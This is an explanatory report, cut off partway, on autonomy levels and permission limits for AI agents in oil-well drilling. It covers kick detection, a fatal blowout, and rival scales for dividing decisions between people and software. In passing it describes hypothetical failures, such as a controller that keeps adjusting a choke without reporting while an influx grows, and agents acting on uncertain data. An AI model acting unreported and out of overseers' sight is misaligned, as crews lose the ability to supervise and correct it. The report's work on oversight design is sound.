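# Autonomy levels and decision limits for AI agents in drilling and other high-risk industrial operations

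## What autonomy levels are for, and how a well is drilled

An autonomy level describes how much a machine may do before a person has to approve it. Companies that drill wells, run process plants and operate mines need these levels because they are giving AI agents work that engineers and operators used to do, and someone has to decide beforehand which of the agents' choices take effect without approval. Drilling is a hard case because its decisions are fast and expensive, many are irreversible, and most of the measurements come from the surface, often kilometres from the bit.

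An agent on a rig may receive readings that show more fluid coming out of the well than the pumps are sending in. It can close the well, warn the driller, or wait for more data. The surplus may be gas, oil or water flowing in from the rock, which drillers call a kick, and an uncontrolled kick can become a blowout. Fluid that enters a well usually changes the return flow and the volume in the surface tanks, or pits, according to PETEX's *Practical Well Control*, a training text from the University of Texas at Austin. The same readings can also have a harmless cause, such as someone moving fluid from a reserve tank into the active ones. The International Association of Drilling Contractors (IADC) includes this transfer as an exercise for rig crews in its *DrillGuide Example* (2020). An agent could also miss a real kick, because gas can dissolve in an oil-based drilling fluid and leave little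 trace in the tanks.

Closing a well unnecessarily wastes rig time and leaves the pipe motionless in the hole, where it can stick, but waiting during a real kick lets more gas in. In a shut-in sequence for human crews on PetroWiki, the Society of Petroleum Engineers' online encyclopedia, "notify company personnel" is step four, after the crew has closed the well. An agent's autonomy level must specify whether the software may also close the well before notifying anyone.

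Autonomy levels give a company shared definitions, so it doesn't have to argue each such case afresh. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), written from inside ExxonMobil, argues that without such definitions an organisation struggles to reason consistently about how much oversight an agent needs, what risk is acceptable and who is accountable.

### The terms

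The word "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares definitions from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's focuses on systems that accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, and Anthropic's on language models that direct their own process and tool use. Zheng and colleagues use a broader definition that does not depend on language models. The definition in this report is similar to theirs. An AI agent is software that observes a situation, plans, and acts through tools or control systems to reach a goal. For example, a program is an AI agent if it detects the surplus flow, checks the tank records for a transfer, and then closes the well or drafts a warning.

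Automation is a machine following steps or rules that people set in advance, such as an alarm that sounds when the tanks gain a set number of barrels. Autonomy is a machine choosing what to do in situations that its rules do not fully specify. For instance, the tank volume may climb while the flow reading stays flat, so one of the two sensors must be wrong. Ryan Carroll of the oilfield services company SLB explained the difference using a rotary steerable system, a tool near the bit that steers the well while the pipe turns. He said the tool will try to hold whatever line it is given, but it has no information about why the well goes that way and cannot recognise that it has drifted from the plan (Whitfield, 2026, *AI still requires human expertise to close the loop, says industry panel*).

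The industry uses "autonomous" more loosely than this. The consultant John de Wardt told the *Journal of Petroleum Technology* (JPT) that many articles and company publications described systems as autonomous when they were not. At least one vendor, SLB, agrees. It published *Where automation ends and truly autonomous drilling begins* (Akkaoui, 2026), which classes most current drilling technology as "advanced automation".

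An agent's capability level is what it is technically able to do, and its permitted level is how much its owner authorises it to do in a given deployment. Software that can detect a kick and operate the closing valves has a high capability level for that job, but a low permitted level if the company connects it only to a warning light. ExxonMobil has an assistant for its oilfield engineers, who review about 20,000 unstructured field reports a year. The software can write its own database queries and run equipment-sizing calculations, but the company restricts it to advice, partly because nobody can reverse a wrong sizing decision once the equipment is in the well. Zheng and colleagues compare this with staffing, where a person who is fully able to do a task may still need a signature first.

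Decision authority is the right to put a particular decision into effect without someone else's approval. A driller who closes the well and informs the company afterwards has authority over that decision, but usually not over the density of the drilling fluid.

These definitions disagree about whether authority is part of autonomy. de Wardt, Cayeux and colleagues, in *Taxonomy Describing Levels of Autonomous Drilling Systems*, include "independent authority to make and execute decisions" in what autonomy is, while accepting that an autonomous system can work with human operators. Eric Cayeux, chief scientist at the Norwegian research institute NORCE, made the same point at a seminar summarised in DigiWells' *annual seminar 2023* (2023), saying that an autonomous system may receive advice from others but decides for itself whether to use it. On that view, a company that takes away a system's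 authority makes it less autonomous, whereas Zheng and colleagues would call it the same system with a lower permission. Zheng and colleagues' usage is easier for whoever writes the permission, because the same software can then have different permissions on two rigs without anyone having to reassess it.

In advisory mode, the agent recommends an action and a person carries it out. In a closed loop, the system measures, decides and acts without a person in between. The operating envelope is the range of conditions and settings within which a system may act, including limits such as a maximum speed for lowering pipe. A safe state is a condition the operation can stay in while people work out what to do.

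### How a well is drilled

A rig suspends a drill string, a long column of steel pipe with a bit at its lower end, and turns it so that the bit cuts rock. Pumps push drilling fluid, which crews call mud, down the pipe and out through the bit. The mud carries the rock fragments back to the surface through the annulus, the ring-shaped space between the pipe and the wall of the hole.

The mud also keeps underground fluids out of the well. Porous rock contains gas, oil or water under pressure, called the pore pressure, and the weight of the mud column pushes back against it. This back-pressure depends on the height and density of the column, according to *Gas Well Blowout and Fire at Pryor Trust Well 1H-9* (2019), an accident report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). If the back-pressure is too low, fluid enters the well, which is called a kick. If it exceeds the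 fracture pressure, the rock cracks and mud drains into the cracks, which is called lost circulation. Heavy losses can also cause a kick, because a shorter mud column exerts less pressure. The drilling margin is the gap between the pore pressure and the fracture pressure.

Routine work changes the pressure within that margin. Pumping adds friction, so the pressure at the bottom of the well rises while mud circulates and falls when the pumps stop. Pulling pipe upward lowers the pressure and can draw fluid into the well, while lowering pipe raises it. The corrections are small compared with the forces involved. According to PetroWiki, an average kick requires increasing the mud density by about half a pound per gallon (60 kilograms per cubic metre) or less.

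If the mud fails to hold the fluid back, the crew relies on the blowout preventer, a stack of sealing devices on the wellhead. One squeezes a rubber-like seal around the pipe, others close steel rams around it, and blind rams shut the hole when no pipe is in it. On the Oklahoma well it investigated, CSB counts the mud column as the first barrier and a person detecting the influx and then closing the preventer as the second. An agent that watches for kicks would take over part of the human judgement in that second barrier.

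Pressure is only one hazard. *Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling* (2021), a paper from NORCE, lists others, including hole collapse, washout that enlarges the hole, and stuck pipe. Pipe can stick when rock fragments pack around it or when pressure holds it against the thick cake that mud leaves on porous rock. Drilling too fast leaves more cuttings in the hole than the mud can carry out, but slowing down to avoid this leaves bare rock unsupported for longer.

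Software already does much of the work in two techniques discussed later. Managed pressure drilling seals the return path and sends the mud out through an adjustable restriction called a choke, so the crew or a controller can change the well pressure quickly without waiting for heavier mud to circulate. Geosteering adjusts the well's path during drilling in response to rock measurements, usually to keep a horizontal well inside a thin productive layer.

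In the Oklahoma accident, the crew was drilling a horizontal section at about 13,000 feet on the morning of 21 January 2018 when gas began to enter the well. Evidence of the gas took an hour to reach the surface in the mud. An acid test on the returning rock suggested that the bit had also left the target shale. The crew drilled on until mid-afternoon with gas burning at the flare, then prepared to pull the pipe and change the bit. Heavier mud would have put more pressure on the gas, but the operator's people were concerned that it might fracture the rock. They chose to pull the pipe with the return line closed, pumping in calculated volumes of mud to replace the steel. By the time the bit reached the top of the curve, the well had taken 20 barrels less mud than it should have, a difference CSB attributes to gas. The well blew out the next day and five workers died.

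### Who decides on a rig

That pumping method was new to the night crew who carried it out. The drilling engineer in Oklahoma City and the operator's two representatives on the rig had agreed on it, and one of the representatives directed the crew to use it. Some of the crew were uncomfortable about pulling pipe without first raising the mud density, but they went along. The engineer looked at the data occasionally from home. At least two companies share authority on a rig. The operator plans the well and is responsible for it, and the drilling contractor supplies the rig and crew. The table shows the usual division of authority, based mainly on CSB's account of this rig.

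| Role | Works for | Typical decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Driller | Drilling contractor | Sets pipe movement, rotation and pump rate from the cabin on the rig floor; watches tank volumes; closes the well at signs of a kick |
| Toolpusher, or rig manager | Drilling contractor | Manages the rig and its crews; can run exercises such as a simulated tank gain |
| Operator's representative, or "company man" | Operator, often on contract | Directs the daily work, including when to pull pipe and by what method |
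| Onshore drilling engineer | Operator, often on contract | Designs the well, including casing depths and planned mud density; follows progress remotely |
| Directional driller, mud engineer, mudlogger | Usually service companies | Steer the well, maintain the mud, and interpret the returning rock |

Emergency rules apply across the whole table. US offshore rules, published in the eCFR, the online federal code, give everyone on a facility the authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger. Work may resume only when the one named individual who holds "ultimate work authority" determines that the danger is absent or has passed. An agent could likewise be allowed to stop an operation but not to restart it.

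Onshore operations are changing. ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, has deployed an AI-enabled monitoring platform across its fleet of more than 120 rigs. MarineLink's *ADNOC, SLB Deploy AI Platform to Manage Drilling Operations* (2026) reports that each engineer is expected to support two to three times as many rigs as a result. If that happens, engineers will have less attention for any one well, and they will rely on the software to identify which wells need checking more than its advisory status suggests.

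### Three kinds of software that people call agents

Some drilling "agents" are equipment controllers that read sensors and adjust pumps, chokes, hoists or steering tools many times a minute or faster. In July 2026 Halliburton reported joining rig automation and managed pressure drilling in one closed loop on a deepwater exploration well for Eni, off Indonesia. The companies reported a drilling efficiency gain of more than 15%, according to World Oil's *Halliburton, Eni achieve industry-first closed-loop rig automation in deepwater Indonesia* (2026). *Governance, Accountability, and Regulatory Compliance of AI-Driven Autonomous Drilling Control Systems*, by Hnatushenko, Khomenko and colleagues, uses "AI agent" for such software and gives it a working interval of 200 milliseconds.

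Planning and steering optimisers work at a slower pace and choose what the controllers should aim for. NORCE's program is a clear example. It searches for the series of actions that minimises the estimated time to reach the end of the current section of the well:

estimated time = Σ *t*(*a*) + Σ *P*(*e*) · *m*(*e*)

Here *t*(*a*) is the time that action *a* takes, *P*(*e*) is the probability of a drilling incident *e*, and *m*(*e*) is the time needed to deal with that incident. Suppose that drilling faster saves two hours but adds a 5% chance of a stuck pipe that takes 100 hours to free. The expected loss is five hours, which exceeds the two hours saved, so the program keeps to the slower rate. In simulated wells, the program drilled aggressively when conditions were smooth and the state of the well was fairly certain and more cautiously when readings became erratic. NORCE has since drilled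 500 metres autonomously with a full-scale rig, according to DigiWells' *2025 friday show* (2025). The formula includes only the delay an incident causes, and the 2021 design did not cover well control, managed pressure drilling, pulling pipe or geosteering. The design also assumed that a driller could take over whenever automatic recovery failed.

Other optimisers do not act on the rig. *Intelligent Prediction and Optimization of Open-Hole Wellbore Multiphysics Stability* (2025) uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to train a policy that chooses drilling-fluid parameters to keep the hole stable. Each step is a new combination of parameters and does not correspond to any moment in the drilling of a real well.

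Language-model systems read text, query databases and run engineering software. *TADI* (Lu, 2026) gives a language model twelve specialised tools and has it check drilling measurements against the written accounts in 1,759 daily reports from the Volve field in the North Sea. *Generative and agentic AI solutions unlock new insights for drilling* (Whitfield, 2026) describes two commercial products. An assistant from the software company Kwantis turns an engineer's question into a database query, and SLB's Tela can interpret well logs and predict specific drilling problems. SLB's Maged Eltom distinguished agents that supply insights from advisory agents that recommend what to do next, and said a human still has to be there in either case.

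These systems handle messy input better than ordinary scripts do. JPT's *Beyond Automation* gives the example of a production forecast that fails because a data file lacks its column headings. A language-model agent can infer the headings from context and continue. But these agents are also less predictable. Fabio Concina of Kwantis said of language models that "you have to expect that sometimes these models will do something unexpected".

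Using the word "agent" for all three leads to mistakes in arguments about autonomy. Requiring a person to approve every action is workable for a language-model agent that proposes a repair to a drilling database, but it would effectively ban a controller that acts five times a second. Evidence about one kind of agent also doesn't carry over to another. Decades of experience with steerable tools that hold a set direction provide very little evidence about whether a language model can write a sound plan for pulling pipe, and a good record in answering questions about old reports is little evidence of an ability to control a choke. The word has another use even within drilling automation. Drilling Contractor's *New taxonomy incorporates drilling-specific complexities into automated systems* (2024) refers to "multiple agents and components" within one system that doesn't involve a language model.

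They also fail in different ways. Havtil's *technical solutions for human monitoring and control in automated drilling operations*, from the Norwegian offshore safety regulator, summarises three hypothetical incidents that NORCE researchers worked through. In the first, a real-time drilling system acts on uncertain data and the driller has too little insight to step in on time. In the second, an AI-based managed pressure system does not show enough of the basis for its decisions, so the operator supervising it has a poor picture of the well. In the third, a language-model planning tool produces a plan containing errors, and people use it without understanding the tool's limits. A faster override would help with the real-time system but not with the faulty plan, which a competent person needs to review before anyone acts on it.

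The boundaries between language models, optimisers and controllers are already blurring, which makes it more useful to distinguish them. A language model could draft a drilling plan and pass it to an optimiser, which would choose the settings for a controller to carry out. The language model itself would only be giving advice, but calling it "advisory" would be misleading unless a person checked the plan at some step, because the plan could otherwise affect the well without human review. The permission therefore has to cover every step from the recommendation to the movement of equipment, whatever each component is called.

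A company that wants to use any of these agents first needs a scale of levels, so that engineers, contractors and regulators mean the same thing by a number. It then has to judge how hard the particular operation is, because a level that suits a well with a wide margin may be reckless on one with a narrow margin, and test the agent against people who do the work well. It can use the results to set which decisions the agent may take alone, and build those limits into the control system so that the agent cannot override them. The crew must stay able to supervise and take over. Field experience will then give the company reasons to raise or lower the level. Throughout, someone has to answer to the regulator and the people on the rig for what the agent does.

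## Choosing a scale of autonomy levels

The scales available to a drilling company measure different things. Most describe how a person and a machine divide a decision. Others grade what the software can do, and some also consider how difficult its operating conditions are. A company that adopts a level without checking what the scale measures may let the software do far more than it intended.

### Who decides, and who hears about it

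Most of these scales derive from one that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in 1978 in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. Their scale has ten levels. PetroWiki's *Levels of automation* has a revised version with eight. The table applies those eight levels to the decision of whether to close the well when the volume of mud in the tanks rises.

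| Level | Division of work | When the tanks gain volume |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person does everything except the physical operation | The driller notices, decides and presses the button that closes the preventer |
| 2 | Person asks for options and picks one | The driller asks, and the software lists closing the well, stopping the pumps to check for flow, or drilling on |
| 3 | Computer suggests options | The list appears without the driller asking |
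| 4 | Computer suggests options and proposes one | The list appears with "close the well" at the top |
| 5 | Computer acts if the person approves | The software closes the well once the driller confirms |
| 6 | Computer acts unless the person objects | The software closes the well after a countdown that the driller can cancel |
| 7 | Computer acts, then informs the person | The software closes the well and sounds an alert |
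| 8 | Computer does everything autonomously | The software closes the well and need not tell anyone |

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when nobody answers. If the system proposes closing a well while the driller is away, the well stays open at level 5 and closes at level 6. Closing a well without an answer is probably safer than leaving it open, despite the risk of sticking the pipe, but reopening one without an answer would be reckless.

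The 1978 scale has more levels at the top because it separates systems by what they report. At level 7 the computer must tell the person what it did. At level 8 it tells the person only if asked, at level 9 only if it judges that the person should know, and at level 10 it acts without reference to the person. This distinction is useful on a rig, where a controller that keeps correcting the choke without reporting it could hold the pressure steady while a small influx grows, and the crew would see nothing unusual. Because of these extra levels, "level 8" is full autonomy on PetroWiki's list but not on the original, so a company that cites Sheridan and Verplank has to state which version it is using.

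In 2013 John Macpherson of the oilfield services company Baker Hughes and several colleagues set out ten autonomy levels for drilling. According to *Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling*, level 1 is completely manual, and at level 10 a computer performs all four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. A Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) lecture attributes these functions to the human-factors researchers Mica Endsley and David Kaber, whose table marks each function with H for human, C for computer, or both. Broadly, computers take over monitoring first, then advice, then decisions and finally control. In Endsley and Kaber's 1999 list, level 3 is "batch processing", where a person chooses and the machine carries out the choice. At level 5, "decision support", the computer also proposes options.

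### A separate level for each function

Macpherson's scale covers four functions but combines them into a single level. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a separate level for each function. Their functions are acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and carrying it out.

European air-traffic researchers turned this idea into a working scheme, the Level of Automation Taxonomy (LOAT). *Not all or nothing, not all the same* (Save, 2014) explains that the older ten-point scale mostly covered decisions, so it needed a lot of adaptation before it could describe the other functions. The team compared 26 automated functions from aircraft and control rooms and drew up four columns. Each column starts at a manual level zero, followed by five levels for acquiring information, five for analysing it, six for deciding and eight for carrying out the action.

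The drilling industry's automation roadmap, a joint project of several companies, adopted the scheme. JPT's *Automation-Adoption Approach Maps Human/System Interaction* (2019) describes the roadmap's scale as having nine points, running from fully manual, through support for a person and automation that a person oversees, to full automation. Save's longest column also has nine levels, counting zero. Alshuwayer (2025), in *Rig Brain*, a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Torino, traces the drilling version to Save's and notes that its two information columns stop at level five, a cap that Cayeux, Macpherson and others have suggested may not suit drilling. Because the columns differ in length, "level 5" alone could mean full automation of information-gathering or a middling level of control. Save avoids this ambiguity by adding a letter, so that A5 refers to acquiring information and D5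 to carrying out an action.

Steering with a bent motor shows why the columns are useful. The directional driller rotates the whole pipe to drill roughly straight, or stops the rotation and points the bend to drill a curve, which drillers call sliding. Steering requires collecting the position measurements, working out where the bit is relative to the plan, deciding how long to slide, and then sliding. JPT's *Drilling-Systems Automation Roadmap Improves Decision Making* describes a bit-guidance system that automates tasks in all four functions, and says that partial automation has value too. Unlike a single number, LOAT can record an arrangement in which a company lets such a system do all the position calculations but leaves the length of the slide to the directional driller.

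### Scales for language-model agents

Two newer scales deal with agents that plan and use tools. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Each of their five levels corresponds to a different role for the user. To show that the level is a design choice, they use the same model, tools and request at every level. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

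At level 1 the user is an operator who plans the research, while the agent offers search terms and summaries but takes no action without the user's approval. At level 2 the user is a collaborator who edits the agent's plan, splits the work with the agent and can take over its tasks at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant, and the agent leads the work and asks for preferences and feedback. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no means of taking direct control. The user is an approver at level 4 and an observer at level 5.

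This scale separates capability from permission well, because a very capable agent can sit at level 1. Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for high-stakes work that needs a lot of expertise. But the scale has two drawbacks on a rig. First, a driller supervising a moving drill string needs to be able to take over at every level, and level 3 may remove that ability. Second, Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI system. If a language model sends settings straight to a drilling controller, the language model is the controller's user. The controller could then be rated level 1, with the language model as its "operator", even though no person took part in the decision.

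Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Agentic AI*, propose five levels for language-model agents in manufacturing:

| Level | What the agent can do | What stays with people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool assistance | Finds documents, summarises data and runs calculations on instruction | Goals, key procedures and final decisions |
| 2. Task execution | Completes well-defined tasks within set boundaries | Anything unexpected |
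| 3. Scenario expert | Handles a whole problem, such as diagnosing complex equipment, and adjusts its plan from feedback | Usually, confirmation of safety-critical and other major decisions |
| 4. Cross-process autonomy | Coordinates several processes, machines and information systems | Supervision of major failures, high-risk operations and conditions outside the authorised envelope |
| 5. Self-evolution | Improves its own knowledge and strategies from long experience | Safety constraints, validation and governance |

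Ren and colleagues call these capability levels, and they mostly measure how broad a job the agent can manage. Level 5 adds learning, which is separate from authority. An agent could learn from every well a company drills and still only advise, while a simple pressure controller acts alone without learning anything. The scale is therefore more useful for deciding what to buy or test than for specifying what an agent is allowed to do. "Levels of AGI" similarly grades AI systems' capability by comparing them with skilled adults. ExxonMobil uses a pair of scales, one for capability and one for permission.

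### The ten traits of drilling autonomy

The drilling industry's own peer-reviewed taxonomy, SPE paper 217754, describes a system's autonomy with a profile of ten traits instead of a single level. De Wardt and colleagues drew the traits from definitions of autonomy in aerospace, control theory and other high-risk fields. They quantify each trait so that raters can compare systems trait by trait. The questions beside the traits are this report's illustrations of what each could involve for a drilling system.

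| Trait | Illustrative question |
|---|---|
| Environment complexity | How variable is the rock, and how much of the well can the sensors measure? |
| Problem complexity | Does the task involve one setting or several that affect each other? |
| Mission | Is the goal to hold a weight on the bit or to reach the end of the section? |
| Risk management | Can the system weigh faster drilling against the chance of stuck pipe? |
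| Dynamic planning | Can it make a new plan when the rock changes? |
| Situational awareness | Can it distinguish a faulty sensor from a real gain in the tanks? |
| Decision-making | Does it choose between actions or only list them? |
| Execution | Does it carry out the action or hand it to the driller? |
| Learning from experience | Does the last well change how it drills the next one? |
| Interaction with agents | Can it coordinate with the crew and with other software? |

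Cayeux, who co-wrote the paper, told the DigiWells seminar that many factors together decide whether a system is autonomous. A company should therefore probably keep the ten results separate. If it added them up, excellent execution could offset poor situational awareness, a dangerous combination on a rig.

In *A Concept for Planetary Drilling Autonomy*, Boelter, Temesgen and colleagues draw on the paper for a one-metre drill intended for the Moon and Mars. They repeat its warning that automation suited to other industries, such as aviation, may not suit drilling, because drillers observe the ground sparsely and from a distance. They also report its requirement that a system judge a plan's consequences over the short, medium and long term. Drilling faster, for instance, saves minutes now, but it loads the hole with cuttings over the next few hours and may leave the pipe stuck when the crew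 pulls it out days later.

The paper's definition of autonomy requires a system to have independent authority, but people can still be involved. According to Boelter and colleagues, the uncertainty and the shortage of data often make collaboration with people necessary. A system can ask the driller's opinion before acting and still be autonomous, but not if it must wait for approval. This definition is a reasonable way to judge whether advertising uses the word "autonomous" correctly, but it is less helpful for a company that wants to grade the many systems that do wait for approval.

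The first two traits, environment and problem complexity, describe the job more than the software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly rates unmanned vehicles on mission complexity, environmental complexity and independence from people. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) quotes an earlier argument by Huang and colleagues that autonomy "cannot be separated from its context of mission and environmental complexity". Feng and colleagues disagree and treat the autonomy level as separate from the operating environment.

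Both sides have a point, because they want the level for different purposes. Anyone comparing how impressive two systems are has to count the difficulty of the job. A thermostat can run unattended for years, but its job is easy. When the level sets what a system is permitted to do, difficulty is better judged separately. Otherwise the level would rise when the well became harder to drill, even though nobody had given the software more authority.

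### One system on several scales

An automatic driller controls how fast the hoist lowers the pipe, so that the bit presses on the rock with a set weight. In this example, a language-model adviser reads the sensor trends and the daily reports from nearby wells, then proposes a new weight. If the human driller presses "accept", the new value goes to the automatic driller. The human driller can also ignore the proposal and enter another value.

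Equipment companies also have their own scales, and the comparison below includes one. Odfjell Technology's *Can Robotics on Rig Floor Make a Difference in Drilling Performance?* puts automatic drilling systems at level 4, "fully automatic machines", which complete a preprogrammed sequence as long as everything goes according to plan. Level 5 is for machines that adapt when the plan changes. Except for Odfjell's rating of automatic drilling systems, the ratings below are judgements based on the published level descriptions, and another rater might place some of them one level higher or lower.

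| Scale | Adviser | Automatic driller | Meaning of "level 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, as revised on PetroWiki | 5: acts if the driller approves | 7: acts and displays what it is doing | Software suggests options and a person chooses |
| Endsley and Kaber, the basis of Macpherson's levels | 5, rated together with the automatic driller | 5, rated together with the adviser | A person chooses and the machine carries it out |
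| LOAT, in Save's version | C2: automated decision support | D4: high-level support for carrying out a sequence | Depends on the column; C3 is "rigid" decision support |
| Feng and colleagues | 1: driller as operator | About 5, within one narrow task | Agent leads the work and consults a person |
| Ren and colleagues | 3: scenario expert | Outside the scale, which covers language-model agents | Agent handles a whole problem, with confirmation for safety-critical steps |
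| Odfjell Technology | Not a machine on the rig floor | 4: fully automatic machine | Includes collision protection that halts a machine |

The adviser's rating ranges from 1 to 5, although its software and authority are the same in every row. Suppose an operator and a drilling contractor agree to permit "level 3". The operator may have in mind PetroWiki's list, where the driller makes every choice at that level, while the supplier has in mind Feng's list, where the agent leads the work and the driller may have no way to take over directly.

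The automotive scale gives the level numbers a further meaning. Erlend Wersland of Equinor, the Norwegian oil company, told the DigiWells seminar that Equinor uses the car industry's classification. In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), level 3 is the lowest level at which the system performs the complete driving task. It is not obvious what the complete task would be on a rig, where drilling, steering and mud treatment belong to different people and often to different companies. Similarly, the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) reports that the maritime field does not consider automotive levels directly transferable to vessels, because the operating environment differs. So when a supplier advertises a Level 3 rotary steerable tool, the buyer has to ask which scale the supplier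 is using.

### What a single number hides

Critics of autonomy levels object that a single number hides differences between functions. The best example in Save's article is an aircraft collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend. Pilots normally disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre themselves. Airbus connected the system to the autopilot, which then flies the manoeuvre while the crew monitors it and can still disconnect it. Some people outside the cockpit concluded that the pilot was "no longer in the loop".

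On LOAT, the decision rating stayed at C4 because the system was already choosing the manoeuvre. Only the rating for carrying out the action changed, from D2 to D6. A single number would either have missed this change or made it look as though the machine had taken over the decision. The adviser's "accept" button is a smaller change of the same sort, since it saves the driller from typing in a value but leaves the decision to the driller.

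A single autonomy level for a whole rig is even less informative. The SPE lecture describes isolated sites of automation in the downhole tools, on the surface and in remote data centres, each at a different level. The downhole tools were the most automated, because the link to the surface carried too little data to control them from there.

Supporters of a combined level can argue that it is easier to remember and to write into a contract. A combined level works best where products are alike and do one job. TRL's *Connected Autonomous Plant Autonomous Capability Framework*, written for construction machinery, notes that the car industry combines its levels and aviation separates them. The framework uses separate stages because construction machines do varied work and because owners upgrade old machines, which then need a new rating. Rigs also do varied work and are upgraded over time. A contractor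 may put new control software on a decades-old hoist, and the change might affect only one function.

Separate ratings have gaps too. A C2 rating for the adviser doesn't show whether it advises on bit weight, mud density or both, and a mistake about density could be far more serious. The company therefore needs a rating for each function of each important decision. Even these ratings don't specify how the driller's screen should be designed. *Beyond Levels of Automation*, which draws on experience with software for planning military airlifts, argues that designers need more detailed guidance than levels can give. That seems right, but it is a reason to add design requirements to the levels rather than abandon them, because the company still needs a short statement of who decides.

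### Levels as a ladder

Numbered levels also suggest that a company should move up them. SAE International says its driving levels are descriptive, not normative, so level 4 is different from level 2 but isn't necessarily better. This distinction is less clear in the drilling literature. JPT recommends LOAT for mapping the move from a manual process "through a timeline to full automation". Readers will reasonably take a low rating as a sign that a company is behind schedule.

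Save gives two examples in which the lower level worked better. The first concerns tools that predict conflicts between aircraft. Some check for a conflict only when the controller asks, while others raise alerts automatically. Validation reports showed that automatic alerts gave better support in simple airspace. Where many aircraft were climbing and descending, the predictions were less accurate and nuisance alerts made the tool less useful, so controllers did better with the version that checked only on request.

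The second example is a tool for sequencing arriving aircraft. One version showed controllers roughly how much time an aircraft had to gain or lose, and the other gave an exact speed and the moment to begin the descent. The exact version was meant to produce a more orderly sequence, but terrain and other local constraints often made its instructions unusable, and controllers could then only bypass it. They preferred the vaguer advice because it let them achieve the same result in several ways. The same choice might arise in designing a drilling adviser, which could recommend "reduce the weight" or give an exact figure.

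These examples show that the best level can depend on how accurate the predictions are, and predictions about a well rest on sparse data. But because the examples come from air traffic control, they don't show that lower levels work better on rigs. The SPE lecture describes an early six-well test in the Bakken shale in the northern United States, where automation made drilling times much more uniform, but the fastest well was still one drilled manually. That result would have suited a company that wanted reliable schedules better than one that wanted a record drilling time.

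The steps are also unequal. *Autonomous systems*, from the industrial automation supplier ABB, puts an important dividing line between levels 2 and 3 of its 0-to-5 scale, below which a person remains in active control at all times. Moving from level 2 to 3 is therefore a much larger decision than moving from 1 to 2. A company can reduce the pressure to keep moving up the scale by recording the highest level it wants for each decision, with the reason, next to the current level. The level can also vary during operations, as PetroWiki points out, so a system might act alone in steady drilling and return to giving advice when the readings become erratic.

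### Criteria for a usable scale

A scale should rest on behaviour that an outsider can observe. An engineer with a simulator and the control-system log can establish whether equipment moved before anyone approved it, but it is hard to tell by inspection whether an agent "understands" the well. The most revealing test may be to let the software make a recommendation and then not respond. Software at Sheridan and Verplank's level 5 should wait, while software at level 6 should act. The engineer can also check whether the software reports what it did, and whether the driller can take control without its cooperation. Users don't reliably know how their software behaves in these respects. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some users of AI agents misunderstood when they needed to take over.

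Assessors can't determine several of the ten drilling traits from a log in this way. They have to infer situational awareness, for example, from how the system performs when an engineer feeds it a false reading. The traits therefore suit a capability assessment better than a quick check of what a system may do.

People who rate the same system separately should also reach the same level. A company can test this before adopting a scale by having two engineers rate a set of functions without conferring. The raw percentage of matches is misleading, because some matches happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

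κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two engineers sort 20 functions into "advises" and "acts", and agree on 16, or 80%. Each puts 14 under "advises" and 6 under "acts". Two people sorting at random in those proportions would agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, so the engineers achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The company could start rewriting the definitions by looking at the four functions they disagreed on. On a longer scale, it could use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It should not treat a disagreement between levels 5 and 6 as small, though, because the two raters would predict opposite results when the driller doesn't answer.

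The third criterion is a rating for each function, and LOAT is the strongest candidate for recording permissions on a rig. A company could borrow Sheridan and Verplank's plainer wording for the decision column. For the automatic driller and its adviser, the entry for changing the weight on the bit could read "software gathers and analyses the data, proposes one value, and applies it if the driller approves". Crews can check that sentence against what they see on the screen more easily than they can check a code such as "C2, D4".

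Finally, the rating should change when the system's authority changes. Suppose the company removes the "accept" button, so the adviser's values go straight to the automatic driller. On Ren and colleagues' scale, the adviser is still a level 3 scenario expert because its abilities haven't changed. On PetroWiki's list, it moves from level 5 to level 7 if it informs the driller of each change, and to level 8 if it doesn't.

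## Judging how hard the operation is for an agent

Before giving an agent authority over an operation, a company should grade the operation's complexity, uncertainty and risk separately. ExxonMobil's procedure for setting permissions includes the question "Is the risk acceptable?", which Zheng and colleagues leave other companies to answer with their own risk assessments. A single overall rating would be a poor answer because it wouldn't show which of the three to reduce, and each has a different remedy. A company can reduce complexity by giving the agent fewer settings to manage, uncertainty by installing another sensor, and risk by adding a barrier.

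Complexity and uncertainty make failure more likely, so the risk grade already includes them, and a company that added the three grades together would count the same problem twice. It can avoid this by using the risk grade to decide whether the agent's authority is acceptable, and the complexity and uncertainty grades to find out what would change that decision. Those two grades also help the company judge how far to trust the risk grade, since any estimate of likelihood is unreliable when nobody can measure the system well.

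Each operation on a well needs its own grades, because an agent has different information and different ways to fail when drilling ahead, adding a length of pipe or pulling the pipe out.

### Complexity

An automatic driller that holds a set weight on the bit has one setting and one target. Controlling the mud pumps is harder for an agent because the pump rate affects several things at once. Pumping faster carries more cuttings out of the hole, but it also raises the pressure on the rock. Pump strokes can also interfere with the signals that downhole tools send through the mud.

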